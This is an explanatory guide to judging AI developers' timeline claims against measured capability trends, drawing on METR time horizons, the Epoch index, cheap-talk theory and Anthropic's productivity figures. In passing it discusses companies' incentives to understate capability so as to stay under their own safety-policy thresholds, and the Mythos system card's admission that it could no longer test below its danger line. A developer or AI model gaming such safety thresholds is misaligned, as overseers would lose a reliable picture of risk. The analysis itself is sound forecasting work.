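# How to weigh AI developers' timeline claims against capability trends after disappointing releases

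## What are timeline claims, capability trends and disappointing releases?

A timeline claim is a public statement by a company that builds AI about when AI will reach some level of ability. Forecasters can also estimate such dates by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line to past measurements of what AI models could do and extending it. The resulting dates can differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, noted that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within one to four years. AGI here means, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Models that project from trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. In the most recent large survey of experts, the middle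 estimate for a related milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047.

The gap becomes awkward when a company's flagship release (a model presented as its main new product, usually with a new version number) falls short of what the company advertised. Someone who relied on the company's dates may well decide to trust them less. Whether they should also expect slower progress from the whole industry depends on what the company said and what the model fell short of.

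### What a developer can mean by a date

Developers' statements about the future come in at least four kinds, which commit the speaker to very different things.

A timeline claim can be a forecast, which is what the speaker thinks will happen, or an internal goal, which is what the company is trying to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has written of an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research alongside its own staff. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, stated a goal for the same month on a livestream quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*: "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher". The belief is much weaker than the goal, because it covers only a share of the work, done together with people, and OpenAI wrote only that this "may" happen. Such a gap is normal, since a team can sensibly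 set itself a target that it has a one-in-three chance of hitting. An outsider can't tell from the target alone whether the chance is one in three or nine in ten.

A statement of possibility is weaker still. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, said that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Pretraining is the stage in which a developer trains a model to predict what comes next across a very large body of data. Hardly anything that happens in 2027 could prove such a statement wrong, and readers learn little from it except that the speaker considers the chance more than negligible.

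By contrast, anyone can check a product promise within days of the release. If a company announces that its spring model will keep a small firm's books without help, accountants will know by summer whether it does.

Press reports blur plans and predictions. On the same October livestream, Jakub Pachocki gave a date of September 2026 for an AI with the skills of a research intern. The Decoder reported that OpenAI "plans to develop" such a system by then, while a writer at The Information called his statement a "very specific prediction". A missed plan and a failed prediction would be rather different evidence of how well the company can forecast, so it is worth checking the speaker's own words before judging the claim's accuracy.

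The milestone in a claim needs the same care as the verb. Altman, in the answer quoted above, called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term. Sarma and colleagues point out that the survey that gave 2047 for machines better than people at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, though a newspaper might well describe both in the same words. Forecasters who want something narrower often use milestones inside AI companies. An Automated Coder is AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. Full automation of AI research means AI that can advance AI development by itself at least as fast as human researchers would. Uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI help than without it, can occur long before either.

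### How METR measures a time horizon

After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. To measure what the finished model can do, testers run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long trends. Early models all score near zero on a hard one, and a few years (sometimes months) later the best models all score near the top, so their scores no longer show which is better.

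METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got around this by measuring tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest, identifying the shell script among four files, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

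METR measured most of those times by hiring skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and recording more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length, and estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable human attempts. The models then tried the same tasks about eight times each, with software that let them run code and use tools. METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

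Finally the researchers fitted, for each model, an S-shaped curve of success against task length:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled human, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the model's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

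The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and the factor is five, it should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, it should also complete about 20% of tasks that take ten hours. A company that advertises "two-hour tasks" may mean either horizon, and a customer who needs reliable work will probably assume the stricter one.

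METR's public explainer, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, addresses several other common misreadings. The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs; when AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved around a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer seeing the code for the first time than to an employee who knows it well.

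The numbers are also rough. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 when METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software, although the model had not changed.

### Doubling times

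Time horizons have grown exponentially, so it is natural to describe their growth by a doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. If the horizon is $h_0$ today and the doubling time is $D$ months, it will be $h_0 \cdot 2^{m/D}$ after $m$ months, provided the trend holds. This is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is why people speak of fitting a line to the trend.

Kwa and colleagues report a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, which is 3,300 times as long. That is a little under twelve doublings in about six years, or roughly one every six months. The trend line through all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days, closer to seven months, because o3 lay above the line.

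Small differences in doubling time make large differences in yearly growth. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which implies about tenfold growth in a year.

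### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons mostly cover software. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which as of mid-2026 combined 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. No model has taken every test, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses a technique from educational testing. If one pupil sat exams A and B and another sat B and C, their marks on B allow a comparison of all three exams and both pupils. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers worked on it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

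The formula resembles METR's:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, or its ECI. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all of these together from the scores alone, without human times or release dates. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on the steeper one and 59% on the shallower one.

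The score's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two. A steady trend adds a fixed number of points to the score each year, whereas it multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. Models mostly rank the same on both measures. Ho and colleagues found that an earlier version of the score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons.

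### From a line to a forecast

A trend line gives one number for each date, but a careful forecaster also gives a range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how she made a forecast that January. The longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress looked as if it might be faster, Cotra raised the figure to 24 hours and used it as the median, the value that the truth was equally likely to fall above or below. She gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon below about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and a one-in-five chance of one above about 40 (the 80th).

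People often misread median dates in forecasts. A forecaster whose median for some milestone is 2032 may still give it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028. That forecaster would agree with a developer who says it *could* arrive by 2028, but strongly disagree with one who says it *will*.

Odds express a probability $p$ as the ratio of $p$ to $1-p$, so a one-in-five chance is odds of 1 to 4. Forecasters can easily update odds on new evidence by multiplying them by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If the odds that progress is speeding up are 1 to 4, and a new result is twice as likely if progress is speeding up as if it is not, the odds become 2 to 4, or a one-in-three chance. Forecasting tournaments score people on how accurate their probabilities are over many questions, and those with a proven record of accuracy are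 called superforecasters.

### Two senses of "disappointing"

A release can disappoint by falling below what its developer promised or what people had come to expect, or by falling below the measured trend. Commentators tend to use "disappointing" for both. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that the public thought GPT-5 was a massive flop even though it was "bang on" the existing trend.

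Suppose, for example, that in January a company's best model has a 50% horizon of four hours, and horizons across the industry are doubling every six months. The chief executive announces that next January's flagship will have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. Two doublings from four hours make 16, so the promise is two and a half times the trend. The flagship arrives on schedule, and testers measure its horizon at 18 hours. Reviewers correctly point out that this is less than half of what the company promised, but it is also about a month ahead of the trend.

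The sensible response is to put less weight on what this chief executive says. The measurement is no reason to expect slower progress than before. The promise depended on progress speeding up, which didn't happen, but it wasn't absurd, because going from four hours to 40 in a year takes a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported for late 2026.

A release can also meet the developer's claim but fall behind the trend, which is easier to miss. If the chief executive had promised only eight hours and the flagship had reached nine, the company would have met its target and the reviews might have been favorable. But nine hours is well below the 16 projected by the trend, putting the model about five months behind. A forecaster should care more about that gap than about the missed promise of 40 hours.

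Whether a release is disappointing depends on whose expectations it is compared with. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress fell far short of that but was still somewhat faster than the historical rate. The year could therefore be a letdown without any company breaking a promise.

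With error bars of a factor of two, the invented flagship's 18 hours could be anywhere from nine to 36. That whole range is below the promised 40 hours, but it includes the 16 hours predicted by the trend. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a task suite that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' results in the same direction. Still, one release can show that a bold promise failed while leaving it unclear whether the trend has changed.

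## Why can a developer's claim inform, and why can it mislead?

The chief executive who promised a 40-hour flagship was wrong, but may have had a reason that nobody outside the company could see. A trend line includes only models that testers have measured, while developers also know about the models they haven't released. But developers have a stake in what others believe about those models.

### What developers know first

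Anthropic gave its staff an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gave the public a detailed account of the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic then offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so most outsiders still couldn't try it. During those six weeks, Anthropic's staff could see, before most outside forecasters, that the company's next model was well above its previous trend.

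Developers also know why a model improved. Anthropic attributed the jump to particular advances by its human researchers, and admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would give away its research. Someone who knew what those advances were could judge whether they would work again on the next model much better than someone who had only a score.

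Developers can see further ahead on compute, because they have to arrange chips and electricity long before using them. In a March 2025 submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts.

Developers can also report how much they use AI internally, which outsiders cannot observe. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's figure that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure is hard to interpret even for someone who trusts it, because three days of work by an AI agent might replace a week of a researcher's time, or only an hour's work that nobody would otherwise have done.

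A developer's experience of using its own model becomes more important evidence as models outgrow the public tests. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its automated research tasks to show that Mythos fell short of the company's danger threshold. It judged mainly from daily experience that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, and it conceded that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to others.

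Developers' inside knowledge seems to give them a head start of a few months, because they can see the models already in training. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited how "even the next few months of models are shaping up". When a developer talks about what AI will do in three years, it is mostly extrapolating like everyone else, though with better data on compute.

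### What developers want others to believe

Short timelines help a company raise money, because they make it sensible to spend enormous sums now. Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* noted that OpenAI announced its research goals as it became a public benefit corporation, a change that gave it more freedom to raise capital. OpenAI therefore had something to gain from the dates, though the timing doesn't show that it picked them to please investors. Short timelines also help with hiring, because a researcher who thinks the decisive work will happen in the next two years has a good reason to join now, and to choose whichever company seems furthest ahead.

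The policies a developer argues for can help or hurt its business. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic used its forecast to argue for stricter export controls on chips, federal testing of AI models, 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, and wider use of AI across the government. Export controls would hold back Chinese competitors, and wider government use would bring in business. But Anthropic also wrote that developers like itself should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and this testing would take time and money.

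Companies also have reasons to understate. A developer that reveals how well a new method works helps its rivals, and one that predicts the automation of most office work alarms voters. Internal rules can also give a company a reason to understate. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress, and the company would have to act if it found that it had reached that threshold.

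OpenAI's language became milder in 2026, when Altman and Pachocki published the "internal belief" about March 2028, which is much weaker than their earlier goal. In the same post, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, they called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The milder wording could mean that they changed their forecast or that they noticed promising full automation had become unpopular.

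Some executives worry that their claims look self-serving. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained that he had said little about the benefits of AI partly because companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists. He thought it "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for promoting what you have already invested in.

A developer's timeline claim can mislead even when it is honest. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found or join AI companies, so the average honest forecast inside a developer is probably too early, even without pressure from investors. Penalties for dishonesty don't correct this bias because the people making the forecasts believe them.

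### When cheap talk carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be checked by the listener. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the two parties' interests are close enough.

Their best-known example applies easily to AI timelines. Let $m$ be how near some AI milestone is, from 0 (remote) to 1 (imminent), with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer knows $m$ and an investor doesn't. The investor chooses a level of commitment $a$ and wants it to equal $m$. The developer wants $a$ to equal $m + b$, where $b$ is the developer's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between $a$ and the level that side wants.

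Exact reports don't work. If the investor believed them, the developer would report $m + b$; the investor would learn to subtract $b$, the developer would add more, and so on. But vague reports can work. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the developer says "far" when $m$ is below 0.3 and "near" when it is above. The investor chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "far" and 0.65 for "near". At the boundary the developer wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent. It prefers to say "far" when $m$ is below the boundary and "near" when $m$ is above, so it tells the truth.

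With two messages the boundary lies at $\tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$. More generally, $N$ different messages can carry information only if

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

A bias of 0.02 allows up to five messages and a bias of 0.1 allows two. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the investor should ignore whatever the developer says.

The "far" message is more informative than the "near" message. An investor who had heard neither would choose 0.5. Hearing "near" raises that by 0.15, while hearing "far" lowers it by 0.35. So a developer known to exaggerate deserves most attention when it plays down its technology. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were making Anthropic perhaps 15–20% faster overall. Because Anthropic sells coding models, this modest figure is easier to believe than a claim that they had doubled the company's speed would have been.

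Real listeners have a harder job than the investor in the model, who knows how biased the developer is and can assume that the developer knows the truth. They often can't be sure of the direction of the bias, because a developer speaks to investors and regulators at the same time. Amodei's small number might have disappointed investors and reassured regulators. A mixed audience can also keep a speaker more honest, if an exaggeration that pleases one group would frighten the other.

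### What a false statement costs

A developer's claim is more credible when the speaker would face consequences for saying something false, and those consequences depend partly on where the claim appears. A podcast remark carries the least risk, because the speaker is improvising, rarely gives a probability, and can later explain that they were speaking loosely. A company blog post is slightly better evidence, since several people have usually approved the wording and critics can quote it for years.

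System cards rank higher because they contain measurements that others can partly check. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its announcement. Anthropic corrected the model's system card the day after publishing it. One correction removed a quotation that the card had credited to Mythos but that came from an older model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models.

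A developer's claims carry the most legal risk when they appear in securities filings. Under US law, a company that offers shares to the public is liable to the buyers for material misstatements in its registration statement, even if it didn't intend to deceive them. Investors can also sue over a podcast remark, but they generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth.

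This ranking works much better for facts than for forecasts. A company's figure for the share of its code that AI wrote last quarter is more reliable in a filing than in an interview. A date for AGI would be only slightly more reliable there, because a sincere prediction that fails isn't a false statement, and lawyers add warnings to the predictions in a filing. The documents in which a false statement would hurt the company most also tend to contain the fewest such dates. For those dates, what the company has paid for is probably more useful evidence. A developer that signs expensive power contracts for 2028 has shown that it expects to need the power.

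### Three wordings of one forecast

Anthropic's best-known timeline claim exists in at least three versions, which differ in how much they commit the company to.

In October 2024 Amodei wrote of powerful AI, "I think it could come as early as 2026", but added that it could also take much longer. In its submission of 6 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the accompanying blog post, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, which contains no claim that strong. Someone who thought the chance was 15% could honestly have written either of the "could" statements, but "we expect" normally means more than 50%. The blog post also dropped most of 2027 from the window.

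The strongest verb therefore appeared in the March document where a wrong claim would have had fewer consequences for the developer, as the ranking above would suggest. The ranking doesn't fit perfectly, because the submission also states flatly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

The milestone shifted as well. In the essay, powerful AI was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and better than the most capable humans at any task a person could do through a computer. Developers could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. By March 2025, it only had to match Nobel Prize winners, it worked through long tasks "much like a highly capable employee would", and the description no longer included the copies or their speed. So the company became more confident about a somewhat easier milestone. The two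 claims could be consistent, but a reader who saw only the dates would miss the change in milestone.

Ryan Greenblatt compared the wordings in late 2025 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He treated the claim as a probability of about 50% by early 2027, while noting that some of the language would fit 25%. His own figure was about 6%. It matters which version Anthropic meant, because a gap between 6% and 25% is an ordinary disagreement between forecasters, while a gap between 6% and 50% suggests that one side has badly misunderstood something. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei went back to softer language, saying that powerful AI might be one to two years away or "considerably further out", with a "decent chance" of the early date and a "very strong chance" of arrival within the next few years.

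OpenAI was more careful about the status of its dates in October 2025. Pachocki described them as internal goals around which the company plans and organises its work, and added, in a passage quoted by Redwood Research, that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said of the September 2026 goal, "we think it is plausible". This is more useful than "we expect" because listeners know that the dates are uncertain planning goals. A company that really does organise itself around a date also has a reason to choose it carefully, since a bad date would lead to misplaced hiring and computing.

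However, OpenAI relied on its own metrics when it announced in September 2026 that it had built its research intern, as Fortune pointed out. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anyone who wants to judge the March 2028 goal fairly should settle the definition and the test well before then.

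### Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure

Claims about the present can be just as slippery. In the Mythos system card Anthropic reported asking its technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about four. (A geometric mean limits the pull of very large answers: for two people who answer 2 and 8, it is 4.)

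The company did not describe its method until nine days later, in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. The survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff picked from a list of options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold uplift, which may have influenced their answers. Anthropic cautioned that quick reactions to such a question don't give reliable figures. A separate survey of 18 staff on Mythos's strengths and weaknesses gives a rather different impression, since only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

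Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists several things that a fourfold productivity gain could mean. The plainest is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. It might instead mean that the AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because a large team can't divide up every problem. Or it might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This differs from the first meaning because much of that work may be charts and experiments that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

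A sincere employee could easily overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. An engineer might spend 40% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, planning and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, the same work takes 64% as long, a speed-up of about 1.6 times. Someone giving a quick answer in a chat window may well be thinking mainly of the coding.

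Greenblatt guessed, with little confidence, that the true serial acceleration was about 1.55, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it nearer 1.5 than 4. If he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches human researchers at AI development would move from five years to about 2.5. Most of that change would come from learning that the models were already much further along than he had thought.

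Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagreed about what a fourfold uplift would do to AI progress. Anthropic's policy is concerned with whether AI has doubled the overall pace, and the company argued that it hadn't, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Greenblatt's rough model is

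$$\text{speed of AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3},$$

where $L$ is the serial labour acceleration and $C$ is the growth in computing for experiments, here fixed at 1. The final third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.

If $L$ is 4, progress goes about 1.75 times as fast, uncomfortably close to the threshold. A doubling takes an acceleration of only 5.3. Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 for $L$ makes progress about 1.18 times as fast, in line with the 15–20% speedup that Amodei had given in February for earlier models. The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt thought anything from 0.3 to 0.7 was somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold acceleration speeds up progress by between 1.3 and 2.1 times. For the same formula to give Anthropic's fortyfold estimate, the exponent would have to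 be about 0.25. Either the company had a much more pessimistic model of what extra labour can do, or it didn't take its survey literally as a measure of labour acceleration, and Greenblatt asked it to say which.

Other surveys give some reason to discount such answers. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, and they put it at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspected that its staff had past research in mind, such as its 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved enormously since that trial, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Mythos, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

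In Anthropic's defence, it never claimed that progress had become four times as fast, and it gave the number in a passage arguing that AI had *not* doubled the pace. It also reported that several early accounts of Mythos making major research contributions proved less significant when it investigated them. A company interested only in hype would have left that out, though the admission also supported Anthropic's conclusion that it was below its own threshold. Other defenders pointed to how quickly Anthropic had been releasing software, which outsiders can at least see.

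One reader objected that people who dismissed this survey would dismiss anything else the company published, even months later. That objection is fair against those who wrote only that surveys are unreliable. If the same survey had come out at 1.2, many of them would have quoted it as proof that AI barely helps. Anyone who would lower their estimate of how much AI helps after a low result has to raise it at least slightly after a high one.

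It is less fair to Greenblatt, who had set out in advance what would persuade him. In late 2025 he wrote for Redwood Research that if, by June 2026, AI was speeding up research engineers about threefold and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would put the chance of fully automated AI research by early 2027 at about 20%. After the Mythos card he asked for the exact survey question, the time people spent answering it, the views of named leaders, and ideally third-party interviews with employees who understood the different meanings of uplift. A company could supply all of this without publishing its research methods. It can show evidence that it can't publish to outside reviewers who must keep it confidential. Anthropic gave outside reviewers some extra detail on the advances behind Mythos, and later in the year it let METR examine internal data on how fast its models were improving.

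## How accurate have developers' own predictions been?

Developers' track record on predictions is thin, though it should be the easiest guide to how much their next claims are worth, since anyone can check it without seeing internal data. Many of the dated claims by company leaders concern 2027 or later, and most of those already due had no agreed test. The best-documented of the claims already due came true about a year late, on what is probably the fairest reading.

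### Ninety percent of the code

In a public interview on 10 March 2025 (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that, a year from then, AI might be producing practically all code.

The first half is a forecast for 10 September 2025 at the latest. The second half only describes a possibility, though people often quote it as a forecast. Amodei also said that human programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. So he wasn't predicting that companies could do without 90% of their programmers by the autumn.

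He didn't say whose code he meant. Two reporters at The Information assumed he meant everyone's, and in September 2025 they asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to assess the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the other available figures were also low. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cited Microsoft's figure of about 30% from April 2025 and a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of recent Python functions by US programmers on GitHub.

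Amodei defended a narrower version that autumn, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly", though journalists repeated his first answer.

Ryan Greenblatt checked the narrower version in October 2025, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic merged, meaning those accepted into code that other employees use or customers might receive. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts would probably bring the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt thought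 most listeners would have had merged code in mind, and concluded that the prediction had failed even at Anthropic.

Anthropic's statements continued to vary with the speaker. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool Claude Code, wrote that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A spokesperson told Nolan that the figure was 70–90%. In June 2026 Anthropic explained the difference in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, whereas Claude's share of merged lines in May was "more than 80%". That count was conservative, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generated automatically.

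In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The company did not specify what counts as a contribution.

### How late was it?

The delay depends on which code one counts.

| Reading | When AI's share reached 90% | Months after the prediction | Months past the six-month limit |
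|---|---|---|---|
| Code on some Anthropic teams | By October 2025 | 7 or fewer | 1 or fewer |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Between October 2025 and February 2026, judging by Greenblatt's and Amodei's statements | 7–11 | 1–5 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Probably between May and September 2026 | 14–18 | 8–12 |
| All code everywhere | Unknown, perhaps by March 2026 | 12 or more | 6 or more |

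The third row is the best test, because merged code is what people normally mean by a programmer's output and Anthropic has published figures for it. Its end date is a little uncertain. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The prospectus gave a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Output may have risen that quickly, but Anthropic may instead have been counting something broader, in which case the 90% in the prospectus isn't directly comparable with the 80% from May.

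Greenblatt had guessed in October 2025 that the 90% mark would be reached nine to 15 months after the prediction. The actual delay was near the top of this critic's range or slightly above it.

The miss should count against Amodei, but it would take several like it to justify ignoring him altogether. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as a median of about 4.5 months and roughly a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves 35% for a later date. If a more sceptical forecaster had given 80% to a later date, the Bayes factor in the sceptic's favour would be 80/35, or about 2.3. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally good should then favour the sceptic by about two to one. Forecasters sometimes measure this kind of evidence in bits, each a factor of two, and 2.3 is a little over one bit. Redwood Research gives about the same figure for Greenblatt's own advantage over Amodei.

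Greenblatt was more bothered that Amodei later declared the prediction true and never clearly corrected himself. By February 2026 Amodei's defence had shifted a little. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also dated the prediction to "eight or nine months ago", although it was eleven months old. This was probably a slip of memory, but it moved the deadline by two or three months in his favour.

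### A true prediction can matter less than it sounds

In the same interview, Amodei called AI writing 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion" and listed stronger ones. The next was AI writing all of the lines, followed by AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish (including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos), and then all of today's tasks. A 90% fall in demand for software engineers would come only after that. He complained that people had repeatedly mistaken AI writing 90% of lines for that fall in demand.

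AI's share of lines is a poor guide to productivity because AI makes extra code so easy to produce. Suppose a company's programmers write as many lines as before, while AI adds nine lines for each of theirs, mostly for charts and small tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of the code but has replaced none of the programmers' lines. The technology writer John Gruber thought something like this had happened across the industry. Looking back at the prediction a year later in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he wrote that AI might well be producing 90% of all new code by then, and that much of it was for programs that would otherwise never have existed.

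In an October 2025 post, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at a company where AI wrote 90% of merged code. One reader expected at least a fourfold gain, provided engineers still checked the quality of the code they merged. Anthropic's later data don't settle the disagreement. The company wrote that an eightfold increase in lines of code was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

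### Testing "powerful AI by early 2027" before it is due

Anthropic's larger prediction, of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, is still unresolved. Greenblatt showed in late 2025 how an outsider can start testing such a prediction long before its deadline.

In the post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt first defined what would count as powerful AI. It would have to be able to automate AI research, nearly all the remote scientific work at almost any given company or laboratory, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The claim would be false if AI was obviously incapable of this at the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027". He expected AI research to be the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

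Anthropic hadn't said what progress it expected along the way, so Greenblatt worked backwards using the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research increasingly speeds itself up. The scenario reaches what he counted as powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025 the real world had only got as far as the scenario's June 2025. To reach powerful AI by March 2027, the remaining 27 months of the scenario would have to happen in 17, so each stage would have to take around 60% as long as it does in the scenario.

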